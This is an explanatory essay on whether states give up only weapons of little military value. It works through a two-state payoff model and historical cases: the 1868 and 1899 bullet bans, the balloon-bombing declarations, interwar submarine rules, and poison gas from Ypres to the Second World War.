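# Military value and the record of arms restraint agreements

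## The claim that states give up weapons they value little

A restraint agreement is an agreement between states to ban, limit or not use a weapon or capability. Most are treaties, some are informal, and a few rest only on each side holding back as long as the other does. States have made restraint agreements about exploding bullets, poison gas, battleships, nuclear missiles, landmines and blinding lasers. Other attempts failed, such as the effort to keep bombers away from cities, and for most weapons states have never tried to reach an agreement. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, surveyed attempts from antiquity to the present and concluded that restraint is the exception.

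A common reading of this record is that states give up a weapon mainly when it is of little military use to them, or when each side's stockpile cancels out the other's. Lawyers and soldiers have made versions of this claim for about a century. If it is right, negotiators can tell in advance which bans are worth their effort, which is why people who want limits on military uses of artificial intelligence now go back to the old cases.

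States seek arms restraint for their own safety and budgets as well as for humanitarian reasons. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin listed three aims: to avoid a war that neither side wants, to hold down the costs and risks of arms competition, and to limit the violence of war if it comes. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, calls these the canonical aims of Cold War arms control.

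### Basic terms

Agreements differ in how much a state gives up by signing. An abolition agreement bars its parties from having a weapon at all, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. A limitation caps the number or type of a weapon that states may keep, as the naval powers agreed to do for battleships at Washington in 1922. A use ban forbids using a weapon in war but lets states own it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas, and Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it would cease to bind them if another state broke it.

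These differences matter because a state that values a weapon highly may still accept a cap on it or a rule about where to aim it. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, gives the example of incendiary weapons, which states kept for use against soldiers while accepting limits on their use where civilians are concentrated.

Verification is how parties check that others comply, using methods that range from satellites to on-site inspections. Some agreements provide for inspectors, while others leave each state to rely on its own intelligence services. The Washington treaty had no provision for verification. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that its parties may have assumed they could watch one another's shipyards.

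### Royse's rule and its successors

In *Aerial Bombardment*, Royse (1928) concluded that states restrict a weapon "in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness". He based this on the records of the Hague Peace Conferences of 1899 and 1907, which governments had convened to limit armaments and soften the conduct of war. The delegates left high-explosive shells, shrapnel, mines and torpedoes alone, but condemned expanding and explosive bullets, which Royse thought inefficient, and bombing from free balloons, which he thought useless.

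Royse also argued that this pattern exists because no authority stands above states at war. Within a country, a government can limit one group's interests for the sake of another's because it has authority over both. Without such an authority, a conference can succeed where the interests of states do not collide, as with the care of the wounded, but it fails when delegates ask a state to give up something vital to its defence.

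He qualified the rule, writing that the Hague conferences gave "no proof of an absolute formula". He named two other restraints on the conduct of war, the threat of reprisals and the pressure of world opinion. He thought this pressure, which he called social sanction, might keep a shockingly indiscriminate weapon out of use for a time.

In his foreword Royse made a bolder and slightly different claim, that no state in modern history had voluntarily curbed an effective weapon "to the disadvantage of the Power possessing the weapon". The quoted condition matters because a weapon can be very effective and still give its owner no advantage if the rival has just as many. An agreement to give up such a weapon would break the rule of inverse proportion but be consistent with the foreword.

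*International Law and Totalitarian War*, an article from the Second World War, applies the simpler version of the claim to the early ban on launching projectiles from the air. The article argues that the ban had humanitarian appeal and that military men saw no need to protect a weapon that seemed unimportant. Once the First World War had shown what bombing might do, governments could no longer agree on a ban.

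Recent writers have lengthened the list of causes. Watts sorts weapons into those that tolerate regulation and those that resist it, and uses six criteria:

- Effectiveness, which may be the most important, covers both access to enemies whom other weapons cannot reach and the power to win a war outright.
- Novelty has a mixed record. States accepted early limits on gas and aerial bombardment and resisted early limits on submarines and nuclear weapons.
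- Deployment is the extent to which armed forces already rely on the weapon. States part more easily with one that they have not yet fielded.
- Medical compatibility concerns the wounds. States readily banned weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays, since field hospitals cannot treat such injuries in the usual way.
- Disruptiveness is the power to upset a military or social order. Those on top have tried to ban disruptive weapons since the crossbow, and have nearly always failed.
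- Notoriety is public disgust, whether spontaneous or the work of a campaign.

Watts concedes that political, cultural and religious circumstances may override all of these.

Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar, studied bans specifically and found eight factors that help them succeed. As Scharre and Lamberth summarise them, a ban does better if the weapon causes needless suffering, if soldiers cannot use it without hitting civilians, if it has not proved very useful militarily, and if other weapons can do the same job. A ban also does better if it is clear and narrow, if earlier rules already cover the weapon, if campaigners and the public care, and if enough states join, including the important ones. Crootof calls public pressure "far from decisive". Including the commitment of important states is awkward because it is close to the outcome that the other seven factors should explain.

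According to Scharre and Lamberth, an arms control agreement has its best chance when its desirability and feasibility are both high. Desirability is whether states want the agreement, which depends on how they weigh a weapon's military value against its "perceived horribleness", including cruelty, harm to civilians and danger to the political order. Feasibility is whether the agreement can work once states want it, which depends on a clear line between what is allowed and what is forbidden, on states' ability to comply and to check on one another, and on how many of them have to take part.

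In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre rank military value first among the factors that make restraint desirable, but they think it too simple to conclude that no useful weapon can ever be banned. Gas is their counterexample. The mere threat of it forces an enemy into masks, which make it hard to breathe, see and shoot straight, yet most states have refrained from using it. They also compare gas with nuclear weapons, which cause far more suffering, yet gas is the one most states have renounced. If horror were the main cause, states would have renounced nuclear weapons instead. The comparison strongly supports the importance of military value, although it rests on a single pair of weapons that differ in many respects.

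The claim therefore has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, a weapon's military value to the states that hold it determines whether they will give it up. In the weak version, military value is the largest of several factors, and the others can sometimes outweigh it. Royse's rule, without his caveats, is close to the strong version; Watts, Crootof, and Scharre and Lamberth all defend something like the weak one. One clear case of states giving up a weapon they valued highly would refute the strong version, but testing the weak version requires comparing many cases because it allows for a few exceptions. Both versions become circular if historians conclude that a weapon was worth little because states gave it up, so the estimate of its value has to come from evidence that predates the agreement.

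### What military value consists of

Military value is what a state expects to gain in war, deterrence or coercion from holding a weapon, compared with the next best means it has. It depends on both the weapon's effectiveness, meaning how well it does its job, and its uniqueness, meaning whether the state has another way to do that job. A laser that permanently blinds enemy soldiers may be effective, but an army that can temporarily dazzle them with another laser loses little by giving it up, while nuclear weapons have no such substitute.

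A weapon's value to a state also depends on who else would have it. In 1804 William Pitt's British government signed a contract with the American inventor Robert Fulton for a plan to attack fleets with "submarine bombs". On 15 October 1805 Fulton blew up a brig in front of Pitt. Six days later Nelson destroyed the French and Spanish fleet at Trafalgar, and the British lost interest. The naval officer J. O. Fisher, who tells the story in the introduction to Royse's book, reports that Earl St Vincent called Pitt a fool for backing a kind of warfare that the leading sea power had no use for and that might deprive it of command of the seas. Fulton's device worked, but it stood to help weaker navies more than Britain's.

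The benefits may offset each other when rivals are evenly matched. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. A railway would give Britain a considerable defensive advantage, at considerable cost, if only Britain built one, and would give Russia an offensive advantage if only Russia did. If both built one, the advantages might "neutralize each other", and Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off. The memorandum still favoured building, but Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

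A weapon of this kind is a cancelling weapon, meaning that its benefit to each side is offset when the rival has it too. Both sides then spend money on it without gaining anything.

### A two-state example

A simple example shows how these parts of military value combine. Suppose that two states each decide whether to hold a weapon. A state gains *a* by holding it, loses *h* if the rival holds it, and pays *c* to build and keep it. If both hold the weapon, each gets *a* − *h* − *c*. If neither does, each gets 0. If only one holds it, that state gets *a* − *c* and its rival gets −*h*.

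Holding the weapon changes a state's result by *a* − *c* whatever the rival does, so without an agreement each state builds if *a* is larger than *c*. A state would prefer a ban that both sides keep if *a* − *h* − *c* is below zero. The table sets *c* at 1.

| Case | *a* | *h* | Both hold | This state alone holds | Rival alone holds | Neither holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak weapon | 0.5 | 3 | −3.5 | −0.5 | −3 | 0 |
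| Cancelling weapon | 4 | 4 | −1 | 3 | −4 | 0 |
| Weapon worth having even if both hold it | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 | −4 | 0 |
| Unequal pair: first state | 6 | 2 | 3 | 5 | −2 | 0 |
| Unequal pair: second state | 2 | 6 | −5 | 1 | −6 | 0 |

Neither state builds the weak weapon because it returns less than it costs, even though it could do a rival real harm. If the two states signed a treaty against it, their behavior would not change. A historian who saw restraint follow the treaty and counted it as a success would be wrong to credit the treaty.

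The cancelling weapon is worth eight times as much to its holder, and here both states want a ban. Each gets −1 if both arm and 0 if neither does. But if one state cheats while the other keeps its word, the cheater gets 3 and the other gets −4. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each state does better by arming whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had armed. If the two meet only once, as Jervis notes, the only rational move is to defect. If they expect to keep dealing with each other indefinitely, restraint can be the better choice, because a state that cheats will later face an armed rival. Scharre and Lamberth find the same thing in wartime, when fear of retaliation in kind restrains armies more than law does.

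When *a* is 6 and *h* is 4, each state is better off if both are armed than if neither is, so neither wants a ban and none is proposed. Both can benefit only if some of the gain does not come at the rival's expense. The weapon might be useful against other countries, for instance, or it might make war between the two less likely.

States that look alike from outside may thus be in quite different positions, which call for different remedies. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, examined how well unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation could slow arms races that arise from different patterns of preferences. Negotiation may help two states escape a Prisoner's Dilemma, but it is much less useful when both states prefer to be armed.

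In the unequal pair, the second state badly wants a ban, which would raise it from −5 to 0. The first state refuses because it would fall from 3 to 0. According to War on the Rocks, an outlet on defence policy, rivals can negotiate without trusting each other, but each must judge that the other sees some benefit in cooperation. This pair does not meet that condition, because the first state sees no benefit.

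The first state might still agree to the ban in return for a concession. The ban would benefit the second state by 5 and harm the first by 3, so a concession worth between 3 and 5 would leave both better off. The United States tried to make such a bargain in 1856, when European powers proposed to abolish privateering, the practice of licensing private vessels to seize enemy merchant ships. Britain and France called it barbarous. Royse recounts that the United States had a small navy and regarded privateers as a reserve force; President Pierce complained that abolition would strengthen the attack of the great naval powers and weaken the defence of everyone else. The Americans would give up the practice only in return for complete immunity for private property at sea, and they did not sign because they did not get it.

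In a zero-sum rivalry, one state's gain is the other's loss, so the first state's *a* equals the second state's *h*. If the two are also evenly matched, *a* is the same for both, so each state's *a* equals its own *h*. The two terms then cancel, and when both states hold the weapon, each is left with −*c*, however powerful the weapon is. With *a* and *h* at 100 and *c* at 1, both states end up at −1 and would still be better off under a ban they could rely on.

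High military value therefore cannot explain a refusal by itself. The additional factor could be the inequality between the first and second states in the table, or the presence of third parties. If two states face a cancelling weapon, with *a* and *h* both at 4, and the weapon is also worth 2 to each of them against a third country, then *a* rises to 6 while *h* stays at 4, and neither state still wants a ban. The obvious solution is to bring the third country into the agreement, but this is hard. Zagare, in *Multilateral Arms Races*, modelled a Prisoner's Dilemma with three players and found that even one extra state multiplies the structural obstacles to an agreement. A pause can still be rational for all of them, most notably when some subset of the states would gain by stopping together.

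Fear of cheating is the remaining candidate, and it does depend on the weapon's power. In an even, zero-sum rivalry, a state that keeps its word and expects the rival to cheat with probability *p* has an expected result of −*ph*, against −*c* if both arm openly. It therefore prefers the agreement only if *p* is smaller than *c*/*h*. If *c* is 1, the state can accept up to a one-in-four risk of being cheated when *h* is 4, but only one in a hundred when *h* is 100. The ban saves the same amount in both cases, but being cheated does more harm in the second. Verification helps by lowering *p*.

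That calculation assumes that a cheated state cannot recover in time. A state that can catch up quickly has less to fear, so Jervis treats the harm a state would suffer from being exploited as the strongest cause of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe. Officials within a state also disagree about how great that harm would be. When American officials argued over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country had a wide enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviet Union built the bomb first.

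## Early bans on new weapons: bullets, balloons and submarines

Governments sometimes have to decide whether to restrict a weapon before they know its military value. In an advance ban, states agree to prohibit a weapon before armies have used it widely in war. The earliest modern examples came from nineteenth-century conferences. States at later conferences wrote rules for aircraft and submarines while navies and air forces were still learning what those weapons could do.

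### Explosive bullets

In the 1860s several European armies developed explosive rifle bullets, at first to blow up the enemy's ammunition cases and to judge the distance to a target. In 1867 Russia altered its bullet so that it also exploded when it hit flesh. The next year Tsar Alexander II asked other governments to join him in renouncing such bullets, and delegates from sixteen states met at St Petersburg.

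*Old Laws, New Bullets* (Trobec, 2026) describes talks in which humanitarian concern and self-interest are hard to separate. The tsar reportedly worried about the welfare of troops, but his delegates also feared an expensive arms race. Prussia wanted to widen the agenda. Britain and France resisted a broader rule, and the British argued that it would be unwise to regulate inventions nobody could foresee. Some historians attribute Britain's position to its army, which was the smallest among the great powers and needed better technology to make up for its numbers.

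The delegates agreed to a narrow ban. In the *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles* (text published by the International Committee of the Red Cross), the parties gave up explosive or inflammable projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. The preamble states that the only aim of war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and that weapons which uselessly aggravate the suffering of disabled men go beyond that aim. Trobec calls the 400-gram line an arbitrary division between rifle and artillery ammunition. The ban let armies keep the explosive shells they relied on and took away a bullet that mainly worsened wounds that would have stopped a soldier anyway. Russia expected every army to buy the new bullet if any did, so for Russia it was also close to a cancelling weapon.

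The parties bound themselves only in wars with one another, and the ban lapsed if an outsider joined either side. This clause removed the obstacle that third parties can pose to a ban on a cancelling weapon. *A matter of time* (Percy and Renic 2025), an *International Affairs* article on advance bans, traces the clause to Britain. Nineteen states joined, nearly all of them European, and Britain gave up explosive bullets only against these states, whose armies could fire them back. It could still use the bullets in its colonial wars, against peoples who mostly had none.

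### Expanding bullets

In 1874, at a conference in Brussels, Sweden proposed extending the ban to soft lead bullets, which flatten in the body and leave similar wounds. The proposal failed because armies would have had to switch to ammunition made of harder metal, at a cost Trobec reports as prohibitive. Smokeless powder later drove bullets so fast that they needed a metal jacket, and jacketed bullets mostly kept their shape. The European armies had already bought them for this reason by the 1890s, so a ban on expanding bullets would cost most of them nothing.

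Britain was the exception. Its soldiers complained that the new jacketed bullet passed through a charging man without stopping him. In 1895 the arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, began making a modified version that expanded on impact, and British forces used expanding bullets on the north-west frontier of India and in Sudan. At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899 the British delegate, Sir John Ardagh, said that a wounded European would stop fighting, but that a "savage" hit two or three times would keep coming and cut off your head.

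Chas (2026) sets out the technical side of the British case for the dum-dum bullet in *Against the laws of humanity*. The best-known evidence against the bullet came from Paul von Bruns, a German professor who had fired expanding bullets into animal carcasses. The British replied that he had tested a different, soft-nosed German bullet. The surgeon Alexander Ogston added that a bullet's speed and weight caused most of the damage, so every modern rifle bullet was cruel. The American delegate, Captain William Crozier, objected that the conference was condemning the dum-dum without proof that it was needlessly cruel. Only Britain and the United States voted against the ban.

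Few armies besides Britain's used the bullet in combat, and Chas notes that a ban offered the other governments an achievement in arms limitation while giving up little. Russia was falling behind in the arms race and did not want to face another new weapon. British commentators complained that their rivals just wanted to deprive Britain of something useful. Public feeling also mattered. Abbenhuis, Bogdan and Wordsworth, in *Humanitarian bullets and man-killers*, attribute the ban largely to a media spectacle about the wounds that British troops had inflicted in colonial wars. The Swiss and Dutch delegations, who put the bullet on the agenda, cannot have been protecting an arsenal like Britain's.

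Britain then went back to an ordinary bullet for the Boer War of 1899–1902, and the *Daily Mail* approved. By the time Britain joined the declaration in August 1907, it had dropped all plans to use expanding bullets in combat. Its military delegates advised joining only if the ban was universal, because they feared meeting an enemy who had such bullets when Britain had none.

This case counts against the strong version of the claim that military value decides whether bans hold. The War Office had called the bullet indispensable before any ban existed, so hindsight did not affect its judgment, yet within eight years Britain gave the bullet up, partly to protect its reputation. But Britain sacrificed less than it appears, because the ban, like the declaration of 1868, applied only in wars between its parties, and substitutes were arriving. In 1914 the surgeon W. F. Stevenson observed that Germany's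 new pointed bullet, which the ban did not cover, tended to tumble inside the body and caused severe damage.

Abbenhuis (2026) recounts in *When is a bullet too deadly to use?* that hunters and police forces adopted expanding bullets, or dum-dums, after 1899, and that belligerents in both world wars accused each other of firing them. The statute of the International Criminal Court has made their use in war a crime since it was drawn up in 1998. The United States still holds that such bullets are unlawful only if their makers intend them to cause superfluous injury.

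### The five-year ban on bombing from balloons

Bombing from balloons was a harder question for the 1899 conference, which also adopted a declaration against gas shells. According to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*, Russia had put the subject on the programme at the end of 1898, when people were speculating freely about future aircraft. Armies had used balloons on a small scale, and nobody could say how useful they would be in ten years.

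The delegates first leaned towards a permanent ban, but Crozier proposed limiting it to five years. He argued that the balloons of the day drifted with the wind, so their bombs would fall on soldiers and civilians alike and decide nothing. A balloon that could steer might one day strike at the critical point of a battle and shorten the fighting, and he did not want to forbid that in advance. The conference agreed to the five-year limit. The ban, which appears in the ICRC's *Declaration (IV,1)*, also covered "other new methods of a similar nature", so it would have applied to the aeroplane, which did not yet exist.

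An expiry date suits a weapon of unknown value. Under the balloon ban, each government gave up something that was useless at the time but could reconsider once it knew more. The ban entered into force on 4 September 1900 and lapsed on the same day in 1905. France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Japan had all ratified it, according to the Dutch government's list of parties, Overheid.nl's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*. Britain had stayed out. Lord Wolseley, then the head of the British army, had urged the forces to explore bombing from balloons, arguing that better weapons make up for small numbers.

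By the time the second Hague conference considered renewing the balloon declaration in 1907, nearly all the great powers had reversed their positions. The later column of the table follows Overheid.nl's *Declaration prohibiting the discharge of projectiles and explosives from balloons*.

| Power | Five-year ban of 1899 | Renewal of 1907 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Did not sign | Ratified in 1909 |
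| France | Ratified in 1900 | Did not sign |
| Germany | Ratified in 1900 | Did not sign |
| Italy | Ratified in 1900 | Did not sign |
| Russia | Ratified in 1900 | Did not sign |
| Japan | Ratified in 1900 | Did not sign |
| Austria-Hungary | Ratified in 1900 | Signed, never ratified |

Steerable airships had been developed in the meantime. The lawyer Arthur Kuhn, writing in 1910, attributed the opposition of France, Germany and Italy to the ban mainly to the progress each had made in aeronautics. They now thought air power might be decisive and would favour them. Britain feared it would undermine the Royal Navy's supremacy, so it backed the ban it had earlier refused.

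Percy and Renic use Britain's change of side to correct the simple rule that useful weapons escape regulation. The prospect of a powerful weapon led Britain to support the ban, but it also turned the likely winners against it, as in the earlier example of an unequal pair. Fear of a rival's future advantage can therefore add a supporter without making an agreement more likely. The best moment for a ban on bombing may have been 1899, when no government could tell whether it would gain or lose, though that uncertainty also made governments unwilling to commit themselves for long.

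The renewal was set to last longer than the original declaration. Under the treaty text from the British foreign ministry, FCDO (1910), it would remain in force until the close of a third peace conference, which never met. But it had almost no practical effect, because it bound its parties only against one another and lapsed if an outsider entered the war. Among the great powers, it could therefore apply only to a war between Britain and the United States. The delegates of 1907 also added a wider rule to the convention on land warfare, which prohibited attacking undefended towns "by whatever means", though a town with a garrison or guns could still count as defended.

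### From the first air raid to the bombing of cities

On 1 November 1911 an Italian pilot dropped small bombs on Ottoman forces in Libya, the first bombing from an aeroplane in war. Italy had not signed the renewal, and the Ottoman Empire had signed but not ratified it. Ethiopia joined the declaration in August 1935, two months before Italy invaded and bombed the country. Italy was still not a party, so joining gave Ethiopia no legal protection.

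By the end of the First World War all the main belligerents had bombed enemy cities. After the war, governments tried again to restrict bombing. The Washington conference of 1922 set up a commission of jurists, which drafted the Hague Rules of Air Warfare in 1923. The rules would have outlawed bombing to terrorise civilians, to destroy private property without military character or to injure non-combatants. They would also have barred crews from attacking a military target in a town if they could not hit it without bombing the population indiscriminately. No government ratified the rules. A proposal to abolish bombers failed at the League of Nations disarmament conference of 1932–34.

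Britain, France and Germany nevertheless began the Second World War with promises to spare civilians from air attack. Scharre and Lamberth find that states at first held back with both bombers and submarines, then gave up when they discovered how hard it was to fight within the limits. British bombers suffered heavy losses by day and missed their targets at night. In 1941 the Butt Report, an official study of photographs from the raids, found that only about a third of the crews who believed they had attacked their target had come within five miles of it. Bombers this inaccurate could hit a city but could not reliably hit a factory. Britain had no other way to strike Germany directly, and in February 1942 it made civilian morale the main target of its bombing. By August 1945 air attacks had destroyed much of Hamburg, Dresden and Tokyo, and American crews had dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima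 and Nagasaki.

### Submarine rules

The traditional law of naval war required a warship to stop and search an enemy merchant ship before sinking it, and to bring the people on board to safety. In the London Naval Treaty of 1930, the naval powers applied this law to submarines. A commander could skip these steps only if the merchant ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted. Lifeboats did not count as a place of safety unless the weather was suitable and land or another ship was close by. A protocol of 1936 opened the rules to every state, and Germany joined that year.

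A submarine of the time had a thin hull, few guns and a small crew, and depended on staying out of sight. Obeying the rules meant giving up the surprise that made it valuable, because its commander had to surface near a ship that might be armed and could radio his position to the nearest destroyer. Britain increased this danger by arming merchant ships and telling them to report submarines. The commander also had to find somewhere safe for the ship's passengers and crew, whom he had no room for on board, and he could spare hardly any sailors to take the captured ship to port.

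At the Washington conference, Britain proposed abolishing submarines altogether. They threatened the sea routes it relied on for food and added little to its surface fleet, the largest in the world. France refused to give up a weapon that let a weaker navy fight a stronger one. Requiring submarines to operate like surface ships would have given Britain much of what it wanted from abolition, so the dispute over how they could be used was still partly about who should have an effective submarine.

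In the First World War, Germany had alternated between restricted and unrestricted submarine attacks, partly for fear of bringing in the United States, before settling on unrestricted attacks in February 1917. In the Second World War, its commanders began under orders to respect the protocol, but the high command lifted the restrictions one by one within months. The United States, which had helped to write the rules, ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found that Admiral Karl Dönitz, who had commanded the German submarines, had breached the protocol. It did not base his sentence on those breaches, because the British and American navies had fought in much the same way.

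Scharre and Lamberth's distinction between feasibility and military value is hard to maintain for submarines. Commanders could have complied by letting merchant ships go, so the rules were unworkable only for a navy determined to cut off its enemy's trade.

### Whether failed rules shaped later law

Percy and Renic think critics dismiss such failures too soon. They argue that negotiators build new law from old law, including law that failed, because it gives them wording, analogies and expectations to use. One should therefore judge an early rule both by its effect at the time and by how later negotiators used it.

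The negotiators who banned expanding bullets at The Hague plainly drew on the St Petersburg declaration of 1868. In 1898 members of the British Parliament voiced suspicion that the dum-dum bullet violated the declaration. The government could answer that the bullet did not explode, but had more trouble denying that it violated the spirit of the text. When Britain objected to the wording proposed at The Hague, the president of the commission on the question compared it with what Britain had accepted in 1868.

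The links are looser for bombing. When French aircraft made their first large raid on German factories, in 1915, France justified it by saying that the factories made poison gas, which suggests that it felt a need to excuse the attack. The League of Nations invoked the 1923 rules when it denounced the bombing of Spain and China in the 1930s. In a 1963 case about Hiroshima and Nagasaki, a Tokyo court held that the rules were customary law, binding even without ratification. States finally agreed on binding rules for air attacks on land targets in 1977, in the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions.

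The protocol came fifty-four years after the draft rules, and the heaviest bombing of cities in history took place in between. The League's denunciations did not stop the raids, and the Tokyo judgment came eighteen years after the bombs. The excuses and pledges are evidence that governments knew of a norm, but they set it aside when it stood in the way of a method they thought they needed. Percy and Renic concede that the early air rules fell tragically short, and that a ban is most likely to succeed when a weapon seems of little use and offends existing moral and legal norms. Their longer-term claim is also hard to test, since almost any failed rule will eventually have some successor.

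The early rules also do not explain why states reached agreement in 1977. By then governments had seen what area bombing did in the Second World War, and in Vietnam American aircraft had begun to destroy bridges with guided bombs. An air force that can hit a bridge gives up less by promising to spare the district around it. Sweden's proposal on soft bullets followed a similar pattern. It failed in 1874, when it would have placed a heavy burden on armies, and succeeded in substance in 1899, after they had changed their ammunition for other reasons. In both cases negotiators could build on older texts, but states did not agree until most of those concerned could comply while giving up little.

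## Chemical weapons: from wartime use to abolition

Poison gas is a harder case for the claim about military value than bullets or balloons. Armies fired millions of gas shells in the First World War, and the great powers kept large stocks for decades afterwards. Nearly every state has since agreed not to possess chemical weapons.

### The gas declaration of 1899 and its gap

The Hague conference of 1899 adopted a declaration against projectiles made to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. Few armies had such weapons, and Watts finds it surprising that states were so keen to ban them so early. The United States stayed out because nobody yet knew what gas shells could do. Captain Alfred Mahan, its naval delegate, remarked that people had always called new weapons barbarous and had adopted them anyway.

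On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French and British lines. The cloud killed or injured about 6,000 French troops, and many others fled. Britain and France protested that the attack broke international law. Germany replied, correctly, that the declaration banned only gas delivered by projectile. But Scharre and Lamberth point out that Germany had already fired gas shells at British troops in October 1914 and at Russian troops in January 1915. Neither attack had any effect.

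A tighter text would probably have made little difference. Within months Britain released its own chlorine at Loos, and both sides then moved on to gas shells, which the declaration plainly forbade. Germany wanted to break the stalemate in the trenches. It also feared that France would use gas first, and mistaken American newspaper reports of a French gas shell may have added to that fear. Any restraint lasted less than nine months, and French troops had tried tear gas grenades in August 1914, although Watts mentions a more generous view that the declaration and the political consequences of breaking it held both sides back for a considerable time.

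### How gas cancels between equals

By the end of the war, the armies had fired about 66 million gas shells. Gas killed some 90,000 people, less than 1 percent of the war's dead, and did little to decide the outcome.

Gas worked at Ypres because the soldiers in its path had no protection. Once both armies had masks, a gas attack killed few of the men who put them on in time, and mainly forced them to fight in protective gear. Such gear hampers movement and impairs thinking. In one later experiment that Watts cites, soldiers wearing chemical protective clothing made 17 to 23 percent more mental errors after seven hours in the heat. The attackers need the gear too, because they have to cross the ground they gassed and the enemy may respond with gas. Both armies then slow down, neither gains, and each has paid for the shells and the masks. In the two-state example, *a* and *h* are roughly equal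 and each side is left with −*c*.

Surprise can give one side an advantage even when both use gas. General Herman Ochsner, who headed German chemical warfare in World War II, thought the attacker had the advantage even against an equally prepared defender, because the attacker could choose the time and place (Legro 1994, *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*). In 1944, British planners suggested that gas might open a gap if the Allied advance stalled in Italy or France. After the first surprise, though, planners expected gas to slow fast-moving operations, so an army that relied on speed had the most to lose from a gas war.

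### The Geneva Protocol

In 1922 the five main victors of the war signed a treaty banning the use of gas, but it never took effect because France did not ratify it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 also banned the use of gas, and extended the ban to bacteriological weapons. France and other great powers attached reservations under which the protocol bound them only towards other parties and ceased to bind them if an enemy or its allies broke it.

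Among states that had gas, the protocol was therefore in effect a promise not to use it first. A state gives up little by making that promise when both sides have gas and neither would gain an advantage from using it. The promise offers less protection to a state without gas, which cannot threaten to retaliate in kind. The United States signed the protocol but did not ratify it for half a century. General Amos Fries, who headed its Chemical Warfare Service, considered gas as "sportsman-like" as the machine gun, and he and his allies in Congress helped to block ratification in the 1920s.

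### Use against those who could not reply

Most of the states that used gas after 1918 used it against opponents who could not retaliate with gas. Italy used it in Ethiopia in 1935–36, Japan in China, Egypt in Yemen in the 1960s, Iraq against Iran in the 1980s, and Bashar al-Assad's government in the Syrian civil war. Italy, Egypt and Iraq were parties to the Geneva Protocol at the time. Scharre and Lamberth report that both sides used gas in the Iran–Iraq War, but Iraq used it first, when Iran had no gas and too few masks. An attacker in that position gains a good deal and risks little retaliation.

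Such use was still rare. Watts cites a count of only six gas wars among the hundreds of armed conflicts in the twentieth century. Many well-armed states fought weaker enemies without using gas, and fear of reprisal cannot explain their restraint.

### Non-use between the main powers, 1939–45

Britain and Germany exchanged pledges at the start of the Second World War not to use gas first. Both had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas, as did the United States and the Soviet Union. None of the four used gas against another on any meaningful scale, even though they destroyed enemy cities.

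Scharre and Lamberth explain this mainly by fear of reprisal. Each side knew that using gas would provoke a gas attack in return and bring no great advantage, so it kept its stocks as a deterrent. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of Marion Girard Dorsey's book on Allied policy, likewise concludes that enemy use would always have been the trigger for Allied use. Britain planned for one exception. If Germany invaded, Britain would gas the ports that German troops had captured, where the dockworkers would have no protection.

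Legro (2000) looks inside the armed forces instead. Germany was not ready for a gas war in 1939 because many of its newest agents were not yet in deliverable form. It then ran short of raw materials, and its early victories with conventional weapons made gas less of a priority. For Britain, Legro puts more weight on military culture, meaning an armed service's beliefs about the best way to fight. British army officers had disliked gas since the First World War, when it had brought civilian chemists and specially privileged companies to the front. The artillerymen in charge of gas seemed to care more about their horses, and the regiments looked down on technical officers.

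The political scientist Richard Price argues that gas became taboo, a weapon that civilised states do not use whatever its effects. In *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, from the American history programme BackStory, he attributes the taboo more to history than to law, because people never grew used to images of civilians choking on gas. Iraq denied using gas against Iran despite abundant evidence, and Price thinks those denials helped to confirm that such use was aberrant. He also objects that fear of reprisal does not explain why governments came to see gas, unlike other weapons, as something to hold in reserve.

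The choice of victims suggests that fear of reprisal kept states from using gas more widely. Italy and Japan used gas on people who could not retaliate, but not on enemies who could. The German government murdered people in gas chambers during the Holocaust, so moral aversion can hardly explain why it did not gas Allied soldiers.

A comparison with bombing supports Legro's argument. In the summer of 1940 Britain and Germany were also refraining from bombing each other's capitals, and each could retaliate if the other attacked first. On the night of 24 August twelve German bombers missed their targets and hit London. Churchill called for retaliation the next day, and about 100 bombers set out for Berlin.

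British officials treated reports of gas very differently from the London raid. Late in 1940 they heard that Italy was preparing to use gas in Ethiopia, and decided not to publicize any attack. In 1942 the army preferred to ignore strong evidence of Japanese gas attacks in China, because it feared that Japan would answer any British retaliation by gassing India. By 1944 India was no longer at risk, but the chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence. Legro concludes that Britain seized on the London raid because its air force had built itself around bombing, and played down the gas reports because none of its services wanted a gas war. The 1944 refusal is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because Germany could still have replied with gas in Europe.

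The same comparison may also reflect military value. Bombing was Britain's only way to strike Germany directly, and gas would have taken up room in the same aircraft. After tests in December 1939, British officers called gas "a potential weapon of great value", but in 1944 the chiefs of staff did not want to give up explosives and incendiaries for it. By their own estimate, gas was effective but no better than the bombs it would have replaced. Legro replies that this estimate was itself a product of the air force's culture, which led it to overrate its bombing.

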